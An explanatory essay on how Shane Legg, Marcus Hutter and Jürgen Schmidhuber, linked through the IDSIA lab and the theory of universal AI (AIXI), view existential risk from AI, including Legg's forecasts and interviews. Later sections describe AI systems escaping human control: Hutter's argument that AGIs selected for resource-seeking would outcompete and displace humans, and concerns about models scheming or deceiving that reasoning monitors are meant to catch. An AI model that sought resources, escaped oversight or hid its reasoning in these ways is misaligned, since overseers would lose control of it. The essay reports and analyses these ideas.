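# Views on AI existential risk among the theorists of universal AI and the Swiss AI lab IDSIA

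## The people and the theory they shared

Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber are artificial intelligence researchers who worked together in the 2000s at IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano, Switzerland. Legg later cofounded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. The three shared a mathematical theory of what intelligence is and how the most intelligent possible machine would behave, but they reached quite different conclusions about whether advanced AI endangers humanity.

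IDSIA takes its name from Angelo Dalle Molle, who founded it in 1988 through a private foundation. In 2000 it became a public institute affiliated with two local universities. Schmidhuber is its scientific director, and his group is best known for LSTM, a neural network that learns from long sequences. According to CERN's profile *Schmidhuber, Jürgen*, his main goal since he was about 15 has been to build a self-improving AI smarter than himself, and then retire.

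Hutter took a doctorate in physics in Munich, according to his *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*. He set out the theory in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which carries a Munich street address. By December, when he restated it in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter 2000), he was writing from IDSIA. So he had the core of the theory before he joined Schmidhuber's institute, which then hosted and helped fund his work on it. Schmidhuber's grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation supported at least one of Hutter's later papers, on a search algorithm for all well-defined problems. Schmidhuber credits the grant in the references to his interview with the blogger Alexander Kruel, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011). He proposed Hutter's algorithm as the starting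 point for his own Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

Legg, a New Zealander, wrote his 1996 master's thesis on Solomonoff induction, one of the two ingredients of Hutter's theory, according to the Wikipedia article *Shane Legg*. He then became a doctoral student at IDSIA. He defended his doctoral thesis on 17 June 2008, with Hutter as research advisor and Schmidhuber as co-advisor, according to the university's notice of the defence, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). The thesis used Hutter's theory to study superintelligent machines and their limits. It showed that simple prediction algorithms cannot be extremely powerful, and that although powerful complex ones exist, nobody can prove that any particular algorithm is one of them. The last part considered whether highly intelligent machines might arrive in the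 foreseeable future, and what that would mean.

By then Hutter had moved to the Australian National University. He has been at DeepMind since 2019, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Marcus Hutter*, and he and Legg still publish together. Schmidhuber kept his post at IDSIA and cofounded NNAISENSE, a company that aims to build general-purpose AI.

Their disagreement depends on a few terms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A future in which people survive but have no say over anything important could therefore qualify. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Legg and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term in the early 2000s, when most of the field thought the idea eccentric. A TIME profile of Legg uses a stricter definition,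 under which AGI can do practically any cognitive task a human can.

Superintelligence is a machine, or a collective of machines, far more capable than humans across almost all tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include both Legg and Hutter, requires a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It places AGI at roughly the level of the median person. These levels are so far apart that an argument about one may not apply to the other.

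### An agent, an environment and a reward

Universal AI is Hutter's theory of an agent that acts optimally in any computable environment. At each step, the agent takes an action, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this with a guessing game. Two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before the coins settle, the player guesses how many will show heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and a good player will notice this after a number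 of rounds and switch.

Legg and Hutter used a reward instead of telling the agent what to do because they wanted a framework that covered agents without language. A dog can't understand an explanation of a trick, for example, but it can learn the trick from well-timed treats. The agent's goal is always to get the reward, but the trainer can attach the reward to anything. The drawback is that the content of the goal is set in the environment, by whoever or whatever hands out the reward.

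An agent that does not know the rules of its environment must guess them from experience, and many rules will fit any finite experience. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people continue with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. People prefer 10 because it follows from a simpler rule, and this preference for simpler rules is usually called Occam's razor.

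Hutter expressed this preference mathematically using Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while a trillion random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print them. An environment is computable if a program can generate its behaviour, or at least the probabilities that govern it. The theory gives each computable environment a starting weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit in its shortest program halves the weight. The weights have to taper off in some way because there are infinitely many computable environments, and no one can spread belief evenly over an infinite list.

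### AIXI

AIXI is the ideal agent of this theory. It starts with all computable environments weighted by simplicity, drops those that its experience has ruled out, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward across those that remain. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the definition on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

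The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, k is the present step, and m is the last step of the agent's life. U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The last sum covers every program q that, given the agent's actions, would produce exactly what the agent has seen so far, followed by one particular future. Each program contributes 2 to the power of minus its length ℓ(q), so futures that short programs generate count as likely. The expression in square brackets is the total reward in that future. The alternating sums and maxima to the left work backwards from step m to step k, averaging over what the environment might do and taking the best action wherever the agent has a choice.

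Programs that would have produced a different past drop out of the sum, and the weights of the others grow in proportion, so learning needs no separate mechanism.

No computer can evaluate this exactly. Finding every program that fits the data would require running all possible programs, and some run forever without producing an answer. No general method can identify which ones, so one can never be certain that the search is complete. Hutter calls AIXI a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm. During his IDSIA years he also had a cut-down version, AIXItl, which he showed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) to be superior, in a technical sense, to any other agent with computing time t and program length l. It needs on the order of t·2^l steps. For programs of 1,000 bits, about the size of one English sentence, 2^l has some 300 digits. Practical approximations exist.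 *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes one, MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the sum over all programs with a restricted family of models and samples possible futures instead of enumerating them.

"Optimal" also has a narrower meaning than it seems to. Hutter proved that no agent can beat AIXI in one environment without doing worse than AIXI in another, which still allows specialized agents to beat it in some environments. Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that agents that begin with knowledge of Earth will do better on Earth, and that nobody should want AIXI to drive a car it has never driven before. Genewein and colleagues likewise concede that a large neural network of the current kind may well outperform AIXI on a fixed set of benchmarks, and that AIXI's advantage appears only as the range of tasks widens.

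### The Legg-Hutter score

If AIXI is the best possible agent, other agents should fall somewhere below it on a scale. Legg and Hutter built that scale. They began with an informal definition distilled from dozens of others, on which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and translated it piece by piece into

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

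Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. The Legg-Hutter score is thus the agent's average expected reward across these environments, with simpler ones weighted more.

Suppose there were only two environments, whose shortest programs were 2 bits and 5 bits long. Their weights would be 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or about 0.228. An agent that earns 0.5 in the first and 1.0 in the second scores 0.5/4 + 1.0/32, or about 0.156. The second agent earns more in total and is perfect in the environment that is harder to describe, but the first agent scores higher because it does better in the environment with the larger weight.

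By the same arithmetic, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores as very unintelligent. Chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the rest. A crude learner that just tallies which actions have led to reward would outscore it. Legg and Hutter were unsure how humans would score. They thought people might do no better than some machine learning algorithms, because human brains are specialised for the human senses.

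A program's length depends on the programming language, which the theory treats as the choice of universal computer. Switching computers changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for long programs but can matter a great deal for short ones. If another universal computer described the first toy environment in 5 bits and the second in 2, the scores would become about 0.053 and 0.266, and the ranking would flip. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the order of agents can change. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and natural choices of computer, and conceded that no one had found an elegant fix. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting. That is a serious objection to using the score to measure intelligence, but it is less serious for the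 argument that Legg, Hutter and their DeepMind colleagues now use the score to make, that intelligence is a continuum extending well past the human level, with AIXI at the far end.

More important for the question of danger, the score measures success at whatever the environment rewards, and nothing in the formula marks one goal as better than another. One program might simulate a hospital and reward the agent for each patient who recovers, while another runs the same simulation with the rewards reversed. The second program is only a few instructions longer. Both belong in the sum, and an agent has to do well in both to get a top score.

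Hutter knew that something had to supply the agent's goal. In 2003 he wrote that humans would eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". He also wrote that AI systems should be useful to humans, and that except in special cases nobody knows the right utility function (the quantity to maximise) in advance. These statements express intentions for how people would use the theory, and no theorem guarantees that they would succeed. One can therefore accept all the mathematics and still be undecided about what goals real machines will have, how quickly they will improve, and whether a world run by machines would be worse than one run by people. The theory does not help at all with the last question, because it ranks agents but not worlds.

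### The 2011 interviews

Some of the best evidence for what Legg and Schmidhuber thought about AI risk comes from an amateur project. Between 2011 and 2013 Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed researchers a short list of questions on the subject and published the replies. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) preserves the template. Kruel told recipients that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic affiliation and was conducting "an informal interview for a community blog". He corrected obvious typos, sent the answers back for review and posted everything he had permission to post.

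Kruel's interviews with Schmidhuber and Legg both appeared in 2011, Schmidhuber's on 15 June. Kruel asked both men about the chance of a catastrophe from "badly done" AI, how fast a machine might improve itself, whether to work out safety before building AGI, and how AI compares with other existential risks. He asked Legg, but not Schmidhuber, for the years by which he gave human-level AI a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance. On self-improvement, the options were hours, days or less than five years for Legg, but only hours or days for Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber's question about humanity being wiped out had no time limit, and he chose to answer for the next few months. The interview was not conducted in person, and Kruel did not ask him about the period after that.

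Because the question specified "badly done AI", respondents were estimating the probability of disaster on the assumption that the AI had been built badly. A respondent who expected competent builders could name a high figure and still think the overall danger small.

The sample was also haphazard. Kruel wrote to well-known people, people his readers suggested, and people he found by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning" and "AIXI", which made him more likely to contact those whose work was close to Hutter's theory. Most of those he had written to by June 2011 had not replied, and a few replied but refused publication. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 experts. Among the 20 who gave full numerical answers, the median dates for human-level AI were 2025, 2035 and 2070 at the three levels of confidence, and most respondents seem to have found human extinction from AI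 implausible. Legg's concern was therefore unusual even in a group that had chosen to answer questions about AI risk, although this sample cannot show how unusual it was in the field.

The interviews give each man's position in his own written words, from before deep learning made AI a large industry and gave both men more reason to be careful about what they said in public. Hutter is not on Kruel's full list of interviewees, *Interview series on risks from AI*, so his views have to come from his papers and later talks, where nobody asked him the same questions.

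Legg ranked AI first among the existential risks of this century. Hutter has described how humans might lose control to machines that outpace them, and has declined to say which of the resulting futures would be desirable. Schmidhuber expects machines to succeed humans as the leading form of intelligence and to lose interest in them. In remarks collected on the website organism.earth, he says AIs will spread from the biosphere through the solar system and the galaxy to the rest of the visible universe, where humans will not be able to follow.

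## Shane Legg's view that AI is the century's leading risk

Legg made an early case for taking superintelligent machines seriously in the closing chapter of his doctoral thesis, which USI accepted in June 2008. He wrote that researchers treated the subject as almost taboo. He argued only that nobody could rule out such machines, and that the consequences would be so large that even a small chance was reason enough to start preparing.

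Much of the chapter is about whether such machines are possible. Legg pointed out that an adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the day could fill a room twice the size of a basketball court and draw 10 megawatts. The wires on a 2008 microchip were 20 times thinner than the brain's axons, carried signals 4 million times faster and could operate at 20 million times the frequency. Machines already beat the best animals at carrying, flying and seeing, so he saw no reason why human intelligence should be the upper limit. He then discussed several ways of building such a machine, including scaling down AIXI, simulating the cortex and evolving an intelligence inside a computer. He could not say whether any would work, but he did not find it obvious that they would all fail.

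Legg thought the danger came from power. Humans dominate other species through intelligence, and a superintelligent machine would by definition be able to achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments. He wrote that if anything ever came close to absolute power, it would be such a machine. He quoted Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely, but thought it perhaps too pessimistic, because power only "amplifies intention". Such a machine could bring disaster or an age of unprecedented prosperity. He wanted people to start work early because societies are slow to settle ethical questions. They argued about racial and gender equality for centuries, and many places still have not accepted either.

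This is a reasonable argument for preparing, but it leaves out how the machine would come to have a bad intention. Legg gave no probability of disaster and no reason to expect hostility or indifference from a machine whose builders had taken no special care. He also moved rather quickly from high intelligence to near-absolute power, since physics and the supply of materials limit what any machine can do. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, took a more guarded view, writing that superintelligence would not necessarily be omnipotent and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the planet's climate. However, a machine could fall well short of omnipotence and still overpower people.

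### The argument with Yudkowsky

Legg was blunter in online discussions. In 2008 he argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the principal research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Legg's thesis had praised the institute as perhaps the leading organisation working on safe AI. Yudkowsky wanted to develop "friendly AI", AI that would stay safe for humanity however intelligent it became. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled realising that a clever argument for going ahead offers no protection if the machine is lethal, and deciding not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe.

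Legg replied in the comments that this strategy was itself risky. He thought anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving it to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race to build one. He preferred to make the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, because that was probably the one that would matter.

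A commenter named Vladimir objected that there was no point in arriving sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. Legg replied, in a comment listed on the user page *Shane Legg*, that it might not be hard to improve on the alternative. He said most AI researchers he talked to thought the idea of AGI safety was nuts, including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would.

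Yudkowsky and Legg disagreed about whether partial safety is worth anything. Yudkowsky thought that being the most careful project would not help if that project still failed. Legg, who cofounded a company to build AGI two years later, thought of safety as a matter of degree. If Legg was right, being first with imperfect precautions could be the best option available, but every group that considers itself more careful than its rivals could reason the same way.

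On Halloween 2009, Legg gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. In *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, Wood (2009) described the last slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s cheap computers would be extremely fast, and that researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get time on the largest supercomputers. Meanwhile, there would be no practical theory of friendly AI. The last prediction held up, as in 2023 Legg still gave only a probability that he and others would solve the problem within five years.

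### What he told Kruel in 2011

Kruel asked Legg for the probability of negative and extremely negative consequences from badly done AI. Kruel defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as human suffering. Legg said the answer depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and technology would likely play a part, but he considered extinction within a million years very different from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. He wrote that he didn't know the probability of the latter: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He did not think anybody had a good estimate.

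The range therefore gives the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI being developed, assuming its builders do a bad job. It is not the probability that AI will kill everyone this century, which also depends on the chance that human-level AI arrives this century, the chance that its builders do a bad job, and the chance of extinction after the first year. If, for illustration, the chance of a bad job were one in three and there were no danger otherwise, the range for the first year would fall to roughly 2 to 17 per cent. Any risk in later years would add to that.

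Legg may not have kept to Kruel's condition that the AI be "badly done", since he never repeated that phrase and his remark about eventual extinction was about technology in general. He also prefaced his tenfold range with "I don't know", which is closer to declining to estimate than to giving an estimate, so it is a mistake to take the midpoint as his view.

Legg thought prolonged suffering quite unlikely. He expected that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of humans would do so efficiently, and he did not think people would deliberately design one to maximise suffering. The first reason does not cover a machine that has some use for humans, or human rulers who use such a machine against other people.

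Legg was firmer in ranking AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, although he said he knew little about pathogens. Kruel's question was again conditional, asking which existential risk would most damage the respondent's long-term goals if nobody did anything to reduce it. A person could therefore put AI first and still expect people to deal with it. The ranking also does not depend on the 5 or 50 per cent figures, since the largest of several risks can still be small.

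When Kruel asked whether safety should be solved before anyone builds AGI, Legg repeated the point he had made to Yudkowsky and called it a chicken-and-egg problem. He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so they could hardly make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but that abstract analysis without a concrete understanding of AGI would be "very shaky". One reader of the interview objected that people can study a space of possible designs, and check which ones are safe, without building any of them. That seems right, but Legg would presumably reply that in 2011 nobody knew which space to study. Much of today's safety work examines large language models, which did not exist then.

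Legg wanted much more money for reducing the risk, but he doubted that money alone would help and thought it might even make things worse. He saw culture as the bigger obstacle, because the study of AGI risk would stay on the fringe until people believed AGI might come within their lifetimes. But he wrote that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might start to panic in secret, which could lead to an arms race. He expected a human team, more than the machine itself, to take the first step well beyond the human level, which would make the behaviour of those companies and governments especially important.

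Later accounts dropped most of Legg's qualifications. After Google bought DeepMind, one press report said Legg thought his own team's advances could wipe out the human race. It cited his ranking and his sentence about eventual extinction, but left out his contrast between one year and a million. *Superintelligence FAQ*, written two years after the purchase, quotes Legg as saying in interviews that superintelligent AI will be "something approaching absolute power". The phrase comes from his thesis, where he wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power if anything ever did. Both accounts are right that he was worried, but they present him as making a prediction when he had said he didn't know.

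### Safety by ethical reasoning

In May 2023 Legg signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability estimate, and signing it was consistent with everything he had told Kruel.

By then he sounded fairly hopeful about a solution. He told TIME that year that he and others had a 70 per cent chance of solving the alignment problem by 2028. The problem is how to make powerful AI behave as its creators intend and not develop harmful goals of its own. He said it might be easier than people thought, and complained that many pessimists had not changed their views even though later work had dealt with difficulties they once raised, such as getting machines to understand human values.

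These odds are more worrying alongside his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by the same year. If the two were independent, the chance of having AGI by 2028 without having solved alignment would be 15 per cent. They are probably not independent, since faster progress in AI could help with alignment or leave less time for it, so 15 per cent is only a rough guide. Still, that is a high chance of the sort of situation he had described on Halloween 2009.

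In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg said that trying to contain or limit a really capable system was probably not a winning strategy, and that its builders would have to make it ethical from the start. He thought an AI should handle a difficult moral decision like a person who calms down, lists the options, works out what would follow from each, and judges the results against their values before acting. To do this, it would need a good model of the world, a good understanding of people and ethics, and reliable reasoning to connect them.

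He contrasted this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In his view, this adjusts the model's first reaction, like training oneself out of a bad habit. It can help a lot, but a model can react in so many ways that correcting a limited number of them is unlikely to be robust.

Patel replied that people worry that a superintelligence will care about the wrong effects of its actions, and that few worry it will fail to foresee them. Legg answered that the system would need a really good understanding of ethics, and that people would have to tell it which ethics and values to follow. That doesn't fully meet the objection, because a system can understand a set of values and have no inclination to act on them. Legg had made much the same point in his early exchanges with Yudkowsky. He wrote that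 a superintelligent machine would want to understand human morality whether it meant to deliver people into paradise or to eliminate them, because the understanding would help it reach either goal. So his proposal depends on getting the system to use its ethical knowledge when it chooses what to do, and he told Patel much less about how to do that than about the reasoning itself.

Explicit reasoning has the advantage that people may be able to read it. Legg is a director and the managing editor of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI that Google DeepMind launched in September 2026. In one of its first essays, his colleagues Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued for keeping models' written reasoning open to inspection, so that people can monitor it for scheming and deception. They also saw a worrying decline in the transparency of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, and thought that competition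 could weaken companies' incentive to improve it. Such competition is an open version of the race that Legg feared in 2011.

At the launch, Legg told the Financial Times that AI capabilities must not outrun safety. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg called a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier releases without pausing them "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". The launch essay, which Legg wrote with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, lists cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, along with the potential loss of control over future self-improving systems. The tone is milder than in 2011, but this is weak evidence that Legg has changed his mind, because in 2011 he was answering a blogger's direct question about extinction, and here he was writing with two other Google executives.

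### When he expects AGI

Legg told TIME that more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer who had just read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he had first predicted human-level AI by 2028, and that he had not changed his mind since. Legg (2009) gave a slightly different history in his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, writing that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to turn this prediction into a probability distribution, 2025 was the mode, or single most likely year, but the chance he gave to the 2030s pulled the mean up to 2028. He put 90 per cent of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

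Legg had two main reasons, one about computing power and the other about algorithms. The fastest supercomputers had been speeding up exponentially for decades, and he expected them to reach 10^18 operations per second by about 2020, so computing power was unlikely to remain the obstacle. The right algorithms were still missing, but neuroscientists were telling him that they had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward. The cortex was harder, but Legg guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce generative models good enough to do its job in an AGI. Generative models learn the patterns in data well enough to produce more of it.

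Legg's hardware forecast was about two years early, as the American supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 on the standard benchmark in 2022. His guess about algorithms held up better than the methods he named, such as deep belief networks, which mostly fell out of use. Large language models are also generative models, trained to predict sequences, and Legg told Patel that this matched his thesis closely. AIXI is an ideal sequence predictor with search and a reward signal added, so building an extremely good predictor solves much of the problem.

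Carl Shulman, a commenter on the 2009 post, asked how Legg could be 90 per cent sure of such a narrow window when other well-informed people disagreed. Legg said that few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar dates, though he admitted his sample was probably unrepresentative. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience who strongly disagreed. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," showing that he would have preferred a later date.

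His two forecasts of 2011 do not agree with each other. In the interview he gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. On his blog on 31 December he left his standing prediction unchanged, a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. In a log-normal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which gives the waiting time itself a longer tail on the late side. To convert this into the same three percentages one has to decide when the waiting begins, which Legg did not specify. Taking 2011 as year zero, the mean is 17 years away and the mode 14. The width of the curve, σ, then follows from

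$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{mode}}=e^{\frac{3}{2}\sigma^2}=\frac{17}{14}$$

which makes σ about 0.36. The median is the mean multiplied by e^(−σ²/2), or about 15.9 years. Multiplying or dividing the median by e^(1.28σ) gives the 90 and 10 per cent points, at about 25 and 10 years.

| Legg's forecast in 2011 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to Kruel | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Log-normal, counted from 2011 | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 |

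The medians are a year apart, but the late dates are very different. Legg told Kruel there was a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive after 2050, while the log-normal puts that chance below 1%. Starting the log-normal in 1999, when he first made the prediction, brings its early date close to 2018 but leaves its late date in the late 2030s. The conditions don't explain the gap either. Kruel asked him to assume no wars or disasters and favourable political and economic development, and the blog forecast also assumed that nothing "crazy" like a nuclear war would happen. Perhaps he answered the interview more cautiously, or more quickly, but he was surer of 2028 than of the width of the distribution.

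On the same day, Legg said he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement and language, essentially all of it learned, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By that deadline researchers had built systems that learned each of these abilities, but apparently nobody had combined them all in one system. The nearest match was DeepMind's Gato in 2022, a single neural network that could caption images, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but could not process sound. Legg's prediction was therefore at least two years too early, though it did describe the kind of system that was coming.

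The main forecast is still open. Legg judged that AGI had not arrived by September 2026, which counts little against the forecast, since the log-normal distribution gave it only a little over a 40 per cent chance of arriving by then. His even-chance date was seven years earlier than the median in Kruel's survey, and recent progress has made his date look the better of the two. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on hard tasks with checkable answers, against about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace at which it would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven 40-hour weeks.

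But METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and Legg defines AGI by its breadth. He told Patel that an AGI can do the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do. This definition is less universal than the Legg-Hutter score. Because that score depends on the choice of computer, he now thinks it natural to use human intelligence in a human-like environment as the reference point. A model that can work for 27 hours on a program but fails at something most people find easy would not meet his standard.

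In a 2025 interview with the broadcaster Hannah Fry, Legg distinguished between minimal and full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most humans typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. To test for AGI, he would first give the system a broad set of ordinary human tasks. If it passed them all, teams of people with full access to its workings would spend months looking for something it could not do. If they found nothing, he would consider the goal reached. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so about 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI comes in 2028. He never specified which of the two he meant in 2011. If he meant full AGI, his predicted date is now several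 years later.

In his latest forecast, from the Financial Times interview of September 2026, Legg still gives minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028, according to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He rejected announcements by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He doubted that it met even OpenAI's own definition, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. In 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did. He now says himself that it hasn't happened, although he can point to a test he proposed before Astra's release.

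Although Legg has long given the same 50 per cent estimate, he must have become considerably more confident that AGI is close. Under his 2011 log-normal distribution, the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 was about 57 per cent. Once most of 2026 had passed without AGI, the same distribution gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would arrive by the end of 2028, yet Legg still said 50 per cent in September 2026.

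## Marcus Hutter's account of losing control, given without a verdict

Legg saw superintelligent machines as a danger to prepare for, while Hutter wrote about them more like a physicist describing what happens near a black hole, a comparison he made himself. Hutter wrote *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) in reply to a long analysis of the singularity that the philosopher David Chalmers had published two years earlier. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology speeds up its own development so much that enormous progress happens in a very short time. Hutter agreed with nearly everything in Chalmers's article and added a description of what the process would be like for those who took part and those who didn't. In *Hutter on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson called Hutter's paper the best response in the journal besides his own.

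Hutter assumed a society of software minds, which he called insiders, intelligent enough to build the next, more intelligent generation. Insiders could be AI programs or uploads, which are simulations of particular people made by scanning their brains. He suggested picturing uploads living in an online virtual world like Second Life. Outsiders are biological humans who watch from the real world at normal speed. He also assumed that no disaster, ban or change of heart stops the process.

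### Inward and outward explosions

Insiders want more computing power, so they design better computers and better machines for making computers, and robots in real factories build them. People help at first, but they are too slow and not clever enough, and soon they can only watch machines rearrange large amounts of matter for reasons people don't understand.

In what Hutter called an inward explosion, machines turn a fixed amount of matter into more and more efficient computers, until it becomes computronium, the best computer that physics allows. As this happens, the insiders' society speeds up. Outsiders could record it and watch it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. If insiders lived a thousand times faster than people, a recording of one day would take almost three years to watch at human speed. Eventually the recording equipment would also fail to keep up,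 and outsiders could measure only coarse statistical properties of the society. Insiders could slow down to talk to outsiders, but human brains can absorb only a limited amount of information.

He also thought the insiders' society might look like random noise to outsiders. Insiders have good reasons to compress their data, such as saving memory. Compression shortens a file by exploiting its patterns, so a perfectly compressed file has no patterns left and looks like random digits. Compressed data does look like noise, but so does a zip file until someone opens it, and outsiders could still see a new factory or power station. The argument does show that outsiders could not follow what insiders were doing without the insiders' help.

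Some people might try to keep up by connecting their brains to computers. Hutter thought this would work only for a while, because only the artificial part of the mind could keep growing. Eventually the biological brain would be unnecessary, and the person would in effect be an insider.

Hutter called the inward explosion interesting but the outward one a threat. In an outward explosion, the computers stay equally efficient but spread through more and more matter, so outsiders have to compete for resources with minds far more intelligent than their own. Hutter thought they would probably have to flee, and that this would work only for a time. In theory, only the speed of light limits how fast the virtual world can expand, so escape would eventually become impossible, "ending or converting the outsiders' existence".

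Hutter believes that a mind depends on how it functions and not on what it is made of, so an uploaded person keeps their identity and consciousness. On this view, people survive when the expansion converts them into software. Someone who thinks an upload is only a copy would call the same event extinction.

The harmless inward explosion could also be the first stage of the dangerous one, unless insiders stop wanting more computing power or somebody stops them. Hutter noted that computing currently grows through both more computers and faster ones, and that expansion usually takes the path of least resistance. But once all the available matter is computronium, an insider who wants more computing power can get it only by taking more matter. Hutter argued that insiders would go on wanting more.

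### The selection argument

Hutter began by asking who sets the goals of superintelligent machines. He supposed that people who build AIs, or alter their own uploaded minds, could try out many goals, such as self-preservation, understanding the universe or gaining power over others. But he wrote that "ultimately we will lose control", because AGIs would build further AGIs if they had any motive to do so.

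A population of agents with different goals would then face a limited supply of computing power. Agents that want computing power would tend to get more of it than the others, and they could use it to spread. The others would gradually die out. Before long, nearly all the remaining agents would want to compete for resources, whatever the original designers intended.

This can happen without anyone building a hostile machine, and a small advantage is enough. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 1,000 seeks resources, and that in each generation resource-seekers leave 10 per cent more descendants than other agents. They would be half the population after about 73 generations and 99 per cent after about 121. If a software generation took a day, the whole change would take four months. Hutter did not think abundance would prevent this, since agents would quickly use up any surplus until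 resources were scarce again.

Hutter expected agents to limit their hostility only where this was in their own interest. His example was that human societies have mostly replaced war with economic competition, because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. This is somewhat reassuring about relations between machines of similar strength, but not between machines and people, because this kind of peace requires each side to be able to hurt the other, and Hutter's outsiders can only run away. He wrote that the virtual world would be neither heaven nor hell for the insiders, since the winners would enjoy the fight and the losers would hate it, but he did not mean this to describe the outsiders.

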